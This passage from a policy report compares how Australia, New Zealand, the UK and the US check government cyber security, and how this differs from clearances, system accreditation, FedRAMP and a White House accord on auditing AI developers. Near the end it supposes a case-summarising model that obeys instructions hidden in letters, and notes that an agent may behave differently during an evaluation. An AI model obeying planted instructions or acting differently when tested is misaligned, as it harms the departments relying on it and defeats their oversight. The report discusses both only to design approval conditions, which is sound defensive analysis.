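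Since 2016, Britain's senior managers regime has made named executives answerable for particular parts of a bank. The regime covers more than cyber security. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved individual behaviour. The firms had an obvious reason to praise the regime to their own regulator, but the result is still some evidence that personal accountability does more than create paperwork.

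Causation is the hardest problem, and a claim for damages could fail on it. If a board carelessly refuses to replace an old server and attackers later break in with a supplier's stolen password, the refusal did not cause the breach. Even if the attackers used the old server, the directors could argue that an AI-assisted attacker would have found another way in, and the Zero Energy results would make that argument more credible.

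Morgan and Kidron's amendment largely avoids the problem because it concerns an executive's part in the organisation's failure to comply with a duty, whether or not the failure led to a break-in. If an executive ignored repeated warnings about the server, a regulator could act against them before anyone attacked it. This would work best if the duty were specific. If the law requires only "appropriate and proportionate" measures, as British regulations do now, an executive can reasonably claim to have thought the old server was acceptable. Even if Parliament adds personal liability later, what it could achieve will therefore depend largely on the secondary legislation that ministers have promised.

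## How governments check compliance with cyber security rules

Cyber security rules change little unless someone checks whether organisations follow them. Governments check their own departments mainly by asking them to assess themselves. Australia and New Zealand rely most on these self-assessments. In the UK, reviewers check some of the departments' answers, and US law requires an independent evaluation of every agency each year.

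| Process | Who gathers the evidence | Who judges it | Who sees the result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: PSPF report | The body | The body | Its minister and Home Affairs; the public sees only totals | The body explains any shortfall |
| New Zealand: PSR report | The agency | The agency | The Security Intelligence Service and, for the minimum standards, the NCSC | The NCSC may raise the minimum |
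| United Kingdom: GovAssure | The department | The department, then an independent or peer reviewer | The Government Cyber Unit | A targeted improvement plan |
| United States: FISMA evaluation | The agency and its inspector general | The inspector general | OMB, the Department of Homeland Security and Congress | Recommendations to the agency |

### Australia's two sets of figures

Non-corporate Commonwealth entities complete their annual security reports in an online portal and can download a benchmarking report after the submission period. The Department of Home Affairs' *Reporting* page says 100 of these entities submitted a self-assessment for 2024–25, and eight corporate entities did so voluntarily.

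The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) Assessment Report 2024–25* shows that 92% of the 100 entities rated themselves effective overall and the other 8% moderate. Technology had the weakest results of the six areas the report covers, with 79% rated effective, 17% moderate and 4% low, according to IDM.

The 79% is a share of government bodies, not the share of security measures that the average body has in place, and it does not mean that anyone tested those measures. The technology area covers cyber security strategies and the management of equipment over its life, as well as technical controls.

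A second report, the Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), is much less reassuring. The directorate surveyed all types of Commonwealth body and received 180 responses, a participation rate of 94%. Only 22% of bodies had reached Maturity Level Two across the whole Essential Eight by June 2025, up from 15% a year earlier. The 22% includes bodies that used compensating controls (GovTech Review, *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed*, 2026).

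The 22% is not quite a compliance rate, because 79 of the 180 respondents were corporate entities and companies, which do not have to reach Level Two. But the two reports together do set a limit on compliance. About 40 respondents reached the level:

180 × 0.22 ≈ 40

Even if all 40 were non-corporate entities, about 60 of the 101 that responded were below the level the PSPF requires. And since 79 entities called their technology security effective, at least 39 of them did so without reaching it:

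79 − 40 = 39

ASD warns that the two reports' results may differ because they use different assessment models. Both figures can therefore be accurate, but a minister who sees only the first would reasonably assume that most departments meet the main technical standard. Similar labels used to make this misreading more likely. Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) reporting for 2023–24 put all 100 entities at an overall "Maturity Level 2 or higher" on the scale the PSPF then used. In the same year, only 15% of surveyed bodies reached Level Two of the Essential Eight.

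The results for each strategy show where bodies fall short.

| Share of bodies at Level Two or higher | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Regular backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| Patch operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Patch applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| User application hardening | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Application control | 57% | 36% | 48% |
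| Restrict administrative privileges | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |

Compliance with the multi-factor authentication requirement fell from 54% to 23% in one year because ASD stopped accepting weaker methods, such as security questions, and began to require phishing-resistant ones. A department could have dropped a level without changing its login system, in which case its earlier score had overstated its security.

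Years of reporting have not been enough to produce compliance. Australia made four of these strategies mandatory in April 2013. iTnews' *Federal government cyber resilience almost unchanged after three years* reports that just under 62% of the 94 entities required to assess themselves said they complied in 2017–18, only three percentage points more than two years earlier. Entities that admitted they did not comply faced few consequences.

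New Zealand's process resembles Australia's. Agencies assess their own protective security each year, now including the ten minimum standards, and choose their own evidence. The main difference is that New Zealand's NCSC planned to use the first round of results when deciding whether to raise the minimum. If agencies have scored themselves generously, the NCSC could conclude that they are ready for a harder target when many have not reached the current one.

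### GovAssure in the United Kingdom

GovAssure, the UK Government's scheme for checking departments' cyber security, assesses individual systems rather than whole departments. A department first lists its essential services and the critical systems they depend on. It then decides how many systems to assess that year, and whether each needs the Baseline or the Enhanced profile of the Cyber Assessment Framework. Its staff assess those systems against the framework in an online tool called WebCAF. A reviewer checks their answers, and the department agrees an improvement plan with central government.

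In *Cybersecurity*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister (Murray, 2025) said accredited outside reviewers verify the results and return them to the Government Cyber Unit. The timetable in the Government Security Group's *GovAssure newsletters and updates* is looser, allowing either an independent review or a peer review. A peer reviewer, presumably from elsewhere in government, would cost less than a company but might hesitate to fail a department that could review their own system the next year.

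The Government Security Group's sample report, *GovAssure Independent Assurance Review Report (IARR)* (2026), is 55 pages long. It covers the contributing outcomes under the framework's four objectives and ends with a table of risks and recommendations. Officials can trace a poor result to a particular system, which they cannot do with the Australian totals.

Before GovAssure, the UK's central government relied on departments' ratings of their own cyber security, which it used to estimate that 25% of government organisations met the minimum standards in 2022. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) calls those data limited and subjective, and says GovAssure has provided better information.

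In GovAssure's first year, from April 2023 to July 2024, 35 departments assessed 72 critical systems. Independent reviewers examined 58 of them, and the other 14 had only a self-assessment. The results showed weaknesses across departments in basic tasks, including knowing which assets they had, monitoring them and planning for incidents. The Government Security Group, which then ran the scheme, told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

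The scheme left out legacy systems on the grounds that many of its recommended controls would not apply to them. In March 2024, departments reported at least 228 such systems and rated 63 of them red, meaning that problems were likely and serious. They had no fully funded repair plan for 120 of the 228. Cyber security was only one of several factors in these self-assessed ratings. The National Audit Office concluded that central government did not know in detail how vulnerable the systems were, or whether departments had isolated them. The exclusion is hard to defend, because when a control cannot work on an old system, a reviewer can still check what the department has put in its place.

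GovAssure was also weak on follow-up. The centre of government had agreed improvement plans with departments by August 2024, but by November it had not asked for progress reports. It wanted to give departments more time, and they would not know whether they had funding until the 2025 spending review. A department could therefore have spent most of a year documenting a weakness without the budget to fix it.

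### Inspectors general in the United States

US federal agencies report their own progress to OMB under FISMA, but the law also requires an independent evaluation of their information security each year. An agency's inspector general, who reports to both Congress and the agency head, does the evaluation or hires an outside auditor to do it. The evaluator must test how well policies and practices work on a representative selection of the agency's systems, not just check that they are documented.

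Inspectors general rate agencies' security programmes on a five-level scale, from ad hoc to optimised. A programme normally has to reach the fourth level, "managed and measurable", to count as effective. An agency that follows its procedures consistently but does not measure the results stays at the third level.

In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that inspectors general had found effective security programmes at 7 of 23 large civilian agencies in fiscal year 2020. These independent evaluators were therefore prepared to fail most of the agencies they examined. The figure cannot show whether the US or Australia is more secure, because it is old and the two countries use different standards. GAO also wanted the Office of Management and Budget to revise its instructions so that inspectors general would rate agencies more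 consistently.

Inspectors general have limited independence in practice. The president can remove most of those at large agencies, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. They also cannot force an agency to act. The inspector general at the Office of Personnel Management had warned about unauthorised systems months before the agency disclosed its breach.

### What auditors find in Australia

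The Australian National Audit Office examines a few agencies at a time, but no outside body evaluates every agency each year. In 2024 it concluded that Services Australia and AUSTRAC were only partly effective at managing cyber incidents, and that neither was well placed to keep working or recover after a significant one. The two agencies accepted all 19 of its recommendations.

Backups illustrate the difference between rating a security control and testing it. In the survey results available to the auditors, 71% of non-corporate entities rated themselves at Level Two for regular backups, a level that includes practising restoration. But neither AUSTRAC nor Services Australia tested restoration for disaster recovery. AUSTRAC did recover material from backups when a business area asked for it, which shows that staff can retrieve particular data, but not that the agency could rebuild its main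 systems after an attacker had wiped them.

In the survey, 82% of entities said they had an incident response plan. Services Australia had one, but it had no process for reviewing, updating and testing its response procedures. AUSTRAC had bought a system to collect and analyse security logs, but the logs it collected did not meet ASD's guidelines.

A later audit reached a similar verdict on the Department of Parliamentary Services, which runs the computer network at Parliament House. Cyber Daily's *Australia’s Department of Parliamentary Services has only ‘partly effective’ cyber security stature* reported in June 2026 that the auditors found the department's cyber security only partly effective. The working group meant to coordinate that security had not met in the 12 months they examined, according to IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight*. The department had also accepted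 risks above its own stated tolerance when it approved new systems, and some systems already in use needed to be reassessed.

The audit seems to have had some effect on the Department of Parliamentary Services. The department drew on it in a review of its security governance that began in December 2025, half a year before the press reported the findings. techpartner.news' *ANAO finds weaknesses in Department of Parliamentary Services’ cybersecurity posture* reports that the department has since received money for a resilience project in the 2026–27 budget.

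An earlier and larger audit covered 18 entities and found only one sufficiently mature across all the Essential Eight criteria, according to FST Media. The audits show that large agencies can have security teams, plans and software and still fail when someone has to use them. Auditors do not choose entities at random, so the one-in-18 result is not an estimate for the whole government. The audits of individual agencies also do not prove that those agencies had overrated themselves, because ASD publishes its survey results only as totals.

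### Why self-ratings run high

Government bodies that rate their own cyber security have an incentive to be generous, because the minister will ask about a low rating straight away, while a gap hidden by a high one causes trouble only if somebody checks or an attacker gets in. Benchmarking can add to this incentive, since an honest "moderate" looks like poor management when 92% of bodies call themselves effective.

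Self-assessments can be too favourable even when the people doing them are honest. Home Affairs' own report, as quoted by IDM, refers to the "optimism bias commonly associated with self-assessment". People who have worked hard on a security programme tend to judge it by their effort. They also know what a vague requirement was meant to achieve, so they interpret it in a way that lets their department pass.

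Missing evidence usually raises a score as well. The Australian National Audit Office found that Services Australia's registers of critical systems and data were incomplete. Suppose a department has 200 systems but only 180 in its register. If all 180 use multi-factor authentication and the other 20 do not, the department will report 100% coverage when the true figure is 90%. The 20 missing systems are probably also the oldest and least protected.

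Senior executives may not have the evidence either. In the Australian Signals Directorate's 2025 survey, only 62% of bodies said they told their senior executives about at least 80% of cyber incidents. In the rest, whoever approves the annual report may not know about many of that year's incidents.

The most common mistake may be to treat a written policy as evidence of what an organisation does. Staff can easily attach a policy to a form, but proving that it works might require them to shut down a payroll system over a weekend and try to restore it, so they submit only the policy. Similarly, the parliamentary working group would have looked adequate on an organisation chart, even though it never met.

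Self-assessment does not always produce favourable results, though. The figure of 22% of bodies at Essential Eight Level Two also comes from their own answers. ASD asks bodies about individual controls and derives the level from what they report, which leaves them less room to overrate themselves overall. More specific questions are therefore the cheapest improvement for a government that cannot afford more reviewers. But a body can still be wrong about each control, so the true figure may be below 22%.

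Outsiders can do little to correct generous ratings because they rarely see the ratings. ASD does not name individual bodies in its report, to avoid helping attackers choose targets. The Australian auditors, after consulting ASD, now publish less technical detail than they once did. In Britain, the sample GovAssure report is marked sensitive, and officials must request the scheme's first-year lessons report from a government email address, according to the Government Security Group's *GovAssure* downloads page.

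The concern about helping attackers is reasonable, but it is weaker for faults that anyone can detect from the internet. An attacker with an AI agent can scan every department for these in an afternoon without an auditor's list, so keeping them secret mostly protects departments from embarrassment. The case for secrecy remains strong for weaknesses inside a network, which an attacker would otherwise have to break in to discover.

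### A yearly check on a threat that changes in months

These checks were already slow before 2026. In GovAssure's 2025–26 cycle, departments chose their systems in September and October, assessed them from November to January, had them reviewed by the end of March and wrote improvement plans in April and May. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos a week after the UK Government's strict 31 March deadline for final reports, so every department based its plan on evidence from before the announcement.

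The cycle lasts nine months. If the growth rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February holds, models would be able to complete cyber tasks nearly four times as long at the end of a cycle as at the start.

Australia's published results are older still. The latest full set came out in February 2026 and describes the position on 30 June 2025, so the figures are now 17 months old. People assessing how well the Australian government is protected against frontier AI have to use them until ASD's next report to Parliament, which is due by the end of 2026.

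Some evidence keeps for a year without much loss. Whether a department has a chief information security officer, or a budget for security, seldom changes in a week. The state of an internet-facing server can change in a day, when a supplier announces a flaw or a technician alters a setting. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, and a check every T days always catches it, the fault will on average go unnoticed for:

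delay = T / 2

| Interval between checks | Average time before a check finds the fault |
|---|---|
| One year | 6 months |
| Three months | 6 to 7 weeks |
| One week | 3.5 days |
| One day | 12 hours |

Even a weekly check would usually find a missed patch only after Australia's 48-hour deadline had passed. An annual report can show only that a department has a process for meeting the deadline, and perhaps that it met the deadline in the cases that were recorded.

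More frequent checks have to be mostly automated, because many departments lack the staff to fill in the form four times a year. According to the National Audit Office, one in three cyber security roles in British central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24, and gathering evidence for reviewers often takes specialists away from fixing the systems.

### Scans, attack exercises and sampled tests

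The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) scans the internet-facing systems of Australian government bodies and sends each body a report every quarter. The bodies don't supply the evidence themselves, so they have little chance to overstate their security. In May 2025 the scans found effective encryption on 32% of government web servers, and only 4% of bodies had it on at least 90% of their servers. ASD's test is strict. A site fails if it accepts even one weak cipher, and a failure does not mean that someone can break in. Even so, the results are surprisingly low given that most of these bodies describe their technology security as effective.

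The share of web servers with effective encryption fell by three percentage points in a year. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) attributes most of the fall to finding servers it had previously missed. In a self-assessment, by contrast, a department gets a better score if it loses track of a badly configured server.

ASD also scans government and industry for critical vulnerabilities when they appear. It carried out 478 of these urgent assessments in 2024–25, up from 365 the year before. In the United States, a 2022 CISA directive required civilian agencies to check their networks for new devices every seven days and for vulnerabilities every 14 days, and to send the results to a central dashboard. These checks go further than ASD's external scans because they cover machines that outsiders cannot reach.

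Scanning each extra system costs little once the tools are in place, but someone has to sort the results, because a scanner may report a flaw that another control already stops attackers from exploiting. Scanning also doesn't test whether a department would notice an intruder or whether the person on call would answer the phone.

**Attack exercises.** Only an attempt to break in tests whether an organisation's defences work in practice. In 2023 a CISA team entered a civilian agency through a web server that lacked an available patch. The team told its contacts at the agency about the server, but the agency still took more than two weeks to install the patch. Its defenders did not notice the team for about five months. A compliance form would not have shown most of this failure, because the agency had security tools and staff to monitor them.

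ASD runs similar long exercises, in which its staff imitate a sophisticated attacker and try to stay hidden. It offers them only to high-priority bodies. Separately, it carried out just two searches for real hidden intruders in 2024–25. The main cost of the exercises is skilled staff. They can also break systems, so the team has to agree in advance which ones it will leave alone. Those may be the fragile old systems that most need testing.

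Frontier models could make this testing cheaper, because the computing for GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy cost very little compared with a human team's wages. A department would still have to pay experts to supervise the model on a live system and confirm its findings. It would be sensible for a benefits agency to start with a copy of its network.

**Sampled tests.** A government can also send assessors to test a selection of controls directly. ASD's specialists do this under a programme that measures bodies against the Essential Eight, but they completed only seven assessments in 2024–25. At that rate it would take more than 14 years to visit each of the 101 non-corporate entities once:

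101 / 7 ≈ 14.4

Assessors do not need to visit everyone to find out how far self-ratings can be trusted. Suppose Home Affairs picked 20 at random from the 79 entities that called their technology security effective, tested them and agreed with 14. The best estimate would be that about 55 of the 79 deserved the rating:

79 × 14 / 20 ≈ 55

With such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere between about 41 and 69. That range is still far more informative than 79 unchecked answers, and every entity would know that it might be in next year's sample. If each test took three assessors three weeks, the whole exercise would take 180 weeks of work, or about four people for a year. According to IDM, Home Affairs plans to pilot verifying self-assessments, starting with the 2024–25 results.

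Demand for assessors is likely to grow as the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) replaces the Essential Eight with less prescriptive guidance, which leaves assessors more to judge. ASD launched the new guidance in October 2026, but its *ASD Essentials* announcement tells organisations to keep meeting their existing obligations until regulators change them. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, said it is better to ask whether security works than whether someone ticked the box, but that someone has to answer the question. Information Age reports that Australia's register of government-endorsed security assessors has just over 400 people, who work mainly for government and large companies.

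## How cyber assurance compares with clearances, accreditation and other security approvals

An Australian department cannot let a new analyst read SECRET files until a vetting agency has cleared the analyst. Governments similarly require approval before using secure rooms, computer systems and suppliers. Cyber self-assessment, by contrast, covers systems that are already running. A department that reports poor cyber security to its minister keeps its computers running while it explains the shortfall and discusses when to fix it.

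### Personnel clearances

A security clearance is a formal decision that a person may see classified information up to a given level. In Australia, a government body or an approved company must sponsor each applicant. The Australian Government Security Vetting Agency, part of the Department of Defence, handles most cases. Its officers check the applicant's identity, criminal record, finances and background, and contact referees. For access to SECRET information and above, the domestic intelligence service, ASIO, makes its own assessment.

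Vetting officers resolve doubts against the applicant. Someone who spent four years abroad will normally be ineligible if nobody can confirm what they did there. But in a self-assessment, missing evidence usually raises the score.

New Zealand separates the investigation for a security clearance from the decision to grant it. The Security Intelligence Service investigates the applicant and makes a recommendation. The chief executive of the agency that needs the applicant then makes the decision, with that outside advice on file.

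People who hold clearances are supervised for as long as they hold them, which is called aftercare. They have to report changes such as a new partner, serious debts or contact with foreign officials, and their managers should watch for worrying behaviour. Australia rechecks holders of its lowest clearance only every 15 years, so it depends heavily on these reports. The United States has largely replaced periodic rechecks with continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records and alert an investigator when something changes. If a concern is serious, the employer can cut off access the same day, and the vetting authority can later suspend or cancel the clearance.

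Aftercare works only if people pass on what they notice. Jack Teixeira, a US Air National Guardsman, held a TOP SECRET clearance when he posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of his supervisors knew he had been looking at intelligence he did not need, but did not tell security officials everything they knew.

### Secure sites

Australian policy divides government premises into five security zones, from areas open to the public to rooms that can store TOP SECRET documents. Before a body uses a room for classified work, someone has to inspect the walls, doors, locks and alarms and certify that they meet the standard for the zone. The body's own security chief can arrange this for most zones, while specialists from ASIO inspect the most sensitive ones. An official then accepts any remaining risk and approves the room for use. The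 certification expires after some years, or sooner if the body makes major alterations.

A physical security inspection can stay valid for years because buildings change slowly and visibly. A cyber assessment can go out of date much sooner, because a technician can accidentally expose a server to the internet by changing one setting.

A server room needs approval both as a room and as part of a computer system. GCSB's *Conducting Certifications* (2025), part of the New Zealand Information Security Manual, allows for separate physical and technical reports because different people may be responsible for each.

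### Accreditation of computer systems

Accreditation is a formal decision that a system may operate, made after someone has reviewed its risks. GCSB's *The Certification and Accreditation Process* (2025) describes four roles in New Zealand:

- the system owner designs, documents and maintains the system
- the assessor inspects and audits it
- the certification authority, normally the agency's CISO, decides whether the controls meet the standard
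- the accreditation authority, who is the agency head or a senior delegate, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Certification confirms that a system's controls are suitable and working, while accreditation is a decision to accept the remaining risk. The CISO might certify a payroll system, for example, but the chief executive could still refuse to accredit it because a breach would do too much harm even with those controls. Conversely, if the system falls short of a control but its owner has compensated for this, the CISO can recommend accreditation with documented limits.

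The GCSB requires an audit of every system as part of certification. The auditor must examine how the controls work in practice, although minor systems need a less detailed review than major ones. An agency that follows this rule therefore has better evidence about its individual systems than its annual self-assessment requires, and could reuse the audits when scoring itself against the ten minimum standards.

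GCSB's *Accreditation Framework* (2025) requires an agency to accredit a system before using it or connecting it to any other system. The agency should renew the accreditation within two years and must do so within three. If the accreditation lapses, the agency may not keep running the system unless the accreditation authority grants a dispensation. It must also warn other agencies with connected systems that the accreditation has expired, so they can consider disconnecting.

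Under GCSB's *Conducting Accreditations* (2025), the accreditation authority can shorten the period or restrict what the system may do. In an emergency, it may also accredit the system before certification if failing to switch it on immediately would have a "devastating and potentially long lasting effect" on the agency. The exception must be recorded, and certification must follow as soon as possible.

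These rules are strict, but for an ordinary system all four roles can belong to the same agency. The director-general of the GCSB is the accreditation authority only for special categories, such as compartmented information, which even most people with a high clearance may not see. For other systems, no outside official can withhold approval if a chief executive neglects accreditation, and the rest of government would learn of the neglect mainly from the agency's own reports.

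The GCSB's texts also conflict over who may accept the risk. In describing the process, the GCSB cites a system owner who is also the accreditation authority as an example of a conflict of interest. In its accreditation instructions, it suggests that the agency head might delegate the authority to several executives, "for example the CISO and the system owner". The passages are compatible only if owners never decide on their own systems and CISOs never accredit what they have certified. An agency that delegates this authority should put both conditions in writing.

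American agencies call the decision an authorisation to operate. Staff categorise the system by risk, choose controls from NIST's catalogue and put them in place. An assessor tests the controls, and the authorising official receives the security plan, the test results and a list of weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official then authorises the system, with or without conditions, or refuses. Agencies used to repeat this process at least every three years. OMB now lets them use ongoing authorisation instead if they monitor the system well enough to keep the official informed.

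### Approval of suppliers

When a department rents a cloud service, it cannot inspect most of what it is approving. Australia and the United States therefore have schemes that let many departments share one assessment.

Under Australia's Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP), ASD endorses independent assessors, who test a system or service against the Information Security Manual. Cloud suppliers usually commission and pay for their own assessments, and ASD recommends a new one at least every two years. The assessor writes a report but does not approve the system or service. Each department's authorising officer reads the report and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for that department's data. ASD once certified cloud services centrally, but it closed its list of certified services in 2020, so departments that want the same service now decide separately.

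The Hosting Certification Framework, run by the Department of Home Affairs, deals with ownership and control. A data centre with excellent locks and encryption could still become a risk if a company answerable to a hostile government bought it. To be certified, a supplier gives undertakings about who owns it, where it keeps data and what will happen if it changes hands. Departments must use certified hosts for data marked PROTECTED, the lowest of Australia's three classified levels. PSPF Release 2026 enables further reforms to the framework, but Home Affairs' announcement did not describe them.

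FedRAMP combines a central decision about a cloud service with a separate decision by each federal agency that uses it. The supplier has an independent assessor examine the service, and FedRAMP reviews the result. Each agency can then rely on that work when it authorises its own use. In its rules for 2026, FedRAMP renamed its own decision from "authorization" to "certification", which makes clear that each agency still has to accept the risk for itself.

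FedRAMP can also withdraw a supplier's approval across all agencies at once. It plans to do this to suppliers that miss the March 2027 deadline for its patching rules.

### Outside auditors for AI developers

Until 2026 none of these approvals covered how AI companies control their own models during development. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed through Elon Musk. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of checks:

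- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they enter computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure someone fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

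The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed some deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

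The auditors will start a month before the standards are due. That order makes sense if they point out gaps in the drafts, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when testing against it. Stan also noted on 6 December that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Like New Zealand's accreditation process, the accord has separate people run the controls, check them and receive the results, but it has no final approval decision. None of its layers requires a company to hold back a model until the auditor is satisfied, and the audit report goes to the company's own board. IRAP assessors also work for the companies they assess, but their reports go to customers who can refuse to buy.

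The commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force has also told the companies to report incidents. A government customer would benefit more from the audits if it could read them, and it could make access a condition of its contracts.

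### The approvals side by side

| Process | Subject | Who decides | Evidence | Frequency | If assurance is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber self-assessment in Australia and New Zealand | A body's compliance | The body | Its own records and judgement | Yearly | Systems keep running, and the body reports the shortfall |
| Personnel clearance | A person | Vetting agency in Australia, chief executive in New Zealand | Records, referees and interviews | Before access, then aftercare and rechecks | No access, apart from approved temporary access |
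| Site certification | A room or building | Security chief, or an intelligence agency for the most sensitive sites | Physical inspection | Before use, at long intervals and after major alterations | No classified work at that level |
| New Zealand accreditation | A system's residual risk | Agency head or senior delegate | Certification audit | Before use, then every two to three years | The system must stop unless it has a dispensation |
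| US authorisation to operate | A system's residual risk | Authorizing official | Security plan, test results and list of weaknesses | Before use, then periodically or continuously | The system should not operate |
| IRAP | A system's or service's controls | The department, using the assessor's report | Documents, interviews and tests | At least every two years for cloud services | The department has no independent evidence for its decision |
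| Hosting certification | A host's ownership and control | Home Affairs | The supplier's disclosures and undertakings | Before certification and when ownership changes | Departments cannot keep PROTECTED data there |
| FedRAMP | A cloud service | FedRAMP, then each agency | Independent assessment and monitoring data | Before certification, then continuously | Agencies should not use the service for federal data |
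| White House accord | An AI developer's internal controls | The company and its board | Internal checks and an outside audit | No set interval | No set consequence |

The largest difference is in the last column. If an Australian department lacks the staff to complete its self-assessment carefully, it submits a poor one and carries on, and nobody outside the department experiences a delay. When a vetting agency is short of staff, however, applicants wait and their employers complain, which gives managers a reason to pay for more vetting officers.

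But agencies often don't do what the table says they "should". The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that 15 of 24 large agencies did not always use FedRAMP to authorise cloud services, and that one of them used 90 services authorised outside the programme. In 2014, the Office of Personnel Management kept systems running without authorisation, and its inspector general could only recommend switching them off.

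Approval has the most power before a department depends on what is being approved. A chief executive can refuse to launch a new chatbot with little loss, but will probably grant a dispensation when a payroll system's accreditation lapses, because the department rarely has a second one. Clearances avoid much of this problem because a department can usually replace one analyst.

### When a supplier replaces the model

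Suppose several governments have approved a supplier's cloud service that summarises case files. The supplier then replaces the AI model inside it with a newer one and leaves the screens, contract and data centre unchanged. The new model writes better summaries, but it also follows instructions more readily, including any that an outsider has hidden in a letter.

| Process | Likely response |
|---|---|
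| Self-assessment | None until the next annual report, which may not mention the change |
| Personnel clearance | None, unless new supplier staff need access |
| Site certification | None, unless the new model runs in another building |
| New Zealand accreditation | The agency decides whether the change calls for reaccreditation |
| US authorisation to operate | The authorizing official considers whether the change affects security enough to need a new assessment |
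| IRAP | The report still describes the old model until the next assessment |
| Hosting certification | None, unless ownership, control or the location of data changes |
| FedRAMP | The supplier classifies the change and follows the rules for that class |
| White House accord | The developer applies its internal controls to the new model, but need not tell the department the results |

Clearances would handle a change of model best if the model were a person, because each clearance belongs to an individual. When a new analyst takes over a desk, the department cannot rely on the previous analyst's vetting. Systems and services, however, keep their approval while the parts inside them change. That is reasonable for a disk drive, which does the same job as the one it replaces, but less reasonable for a model that reads the files and writes the summaries.

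In New Zealand, the GCSB's list of reasons that "could" lead an agency to reaccredit a system includes significant changes to the system and new threats. The warnings about frontier AI might therefore justify an early review even if the model stayed the same. Neither reason obliges the agency to act before the two or three years are up. However, agencies must have a formal process for assuring themselves that outside parties continue to meet their security expectations. An agency needs to know about model changes to do this, so it could use that rule to make the supplier report them.

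FedRAMP has the most developed rules for significant changes, which NIST defines as those likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system" (quoted in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*). Suppliers previously had to submit a request before making such a change. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* announced that they could choose to notify their government customers instead.

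FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* sets out the order in which a supplier classifies a change:

1. If the change is not significant, the notification rules do not apply.
2. If it would move the service to another certification class, the service needs a new assessment.
3. If it is routine and recurring, such as ordinary patching, the supplier follows the lightest rules.
4. If it is transformative, the supplier follows the strictest of the notification rules.
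5. Any other significant change is adaptive.

A new model would probably be classed as either an adaptive or a transformative change. In an early draft of the rules, FedRAMP described adaptive changes as significant but routine and transformative ones as major changes in functionality. Suppliers had to consult agencies before making transformative changes but not adaptive ones. The compliance company Ignyte says that under the final process suppliers must tell customers about an adaptive change within 14 days. If a new model were classed as adaptive, a department could be using it for up to two weeks before being told.

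A supplier could argue that the new model is an adaptive change because the service still summarises files. An agency could reply that the model is the main component and replacing it changes how the whole service behaves. The agency has the better argument for a new generation of model, but the supplier has a reason to disagree because the adaptive route is quicker. FedRAMP foresaw this kind of dispute and asked in its consultation, *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, whether the test of a "major component or functionality" was clear enough for reasonable people to apply consistently. An official example about AI models would settle more cases than a longer definition.

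Under *Significant Change Notifications* (2025), FedRAMP can still delay a supplier's changes or require advance approval if the supplier is under a formal corrective action plan. This restores the old process for suppliers with a poor record. For other suppliers, the agency's authorizing official has more responsibility. The same document states that officials who approve these services "are expected to account for the risk" that suppliers will change them, so an official who approves the summarising service is also accepting models that do not exist yet.

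A fixed approval quickly goes out of date when the service keeps changing. If the supplier replaces the model every four months, a two-year accreditation will cover six models, but the assessor will have tested only the first. If the agency instead required full approval for each new model, it could always be about one model behind. Ignyte says FedRAMP's old change requests could take three to four months, so an agency might approve each model just as its successor arrived. That delay might be tolerable until the supplier withdrew the old model.

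Attackers' models change as well. If AISI's February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time held, the length of cyber task that models could complete would grow about 34-fold during a two-year accreditation and about 200-fold over three years:

2^(24/4.7) ≈ 34

2^(36/4.7) ≈ 202

Nobody should rely on a trend continuing that long, but even a much slower one would make a three-year-old judgement about residual risk doubtful.

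An approval can last longer if it covers the limits around the model instead of the model itself. For the summarising service, the authorising officer could approve any model that meets four conditions:

- the service can read only the case in hand and cannot change payment details, whichever model it uses
- the supplier gives 30 days' notice and keeps the old model available during that time
- the new model passes the department's own tests, including letters with hidden instructions
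- permission ends automatically if the supplier switches models without notice

The access limit is the most reliable of these conditions because it does not depend on predicting how the model will behave. Tests are less reliable because an agent may behave differently during an evaluation. The department cannot credibly enforce the last condition if it has already cut the staff who could read the letters instead.

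This approach would not suit every change. If the supplier turned the summarising service into an agent that could approve claims, the service would fall outside the old limits, and the department should start again with a full accreditation.

### Stopping power and its cost

The strongest evidence against strict approval is how long it has taken. The US government's backlog of background investigations reached about 725,000 cases in 2018. When OMB ordered reforms to FedRAMP in July 2024, authorisations were taking more than a year on average, according to the General Services Administration, which runs the programme (GSA, 2025).

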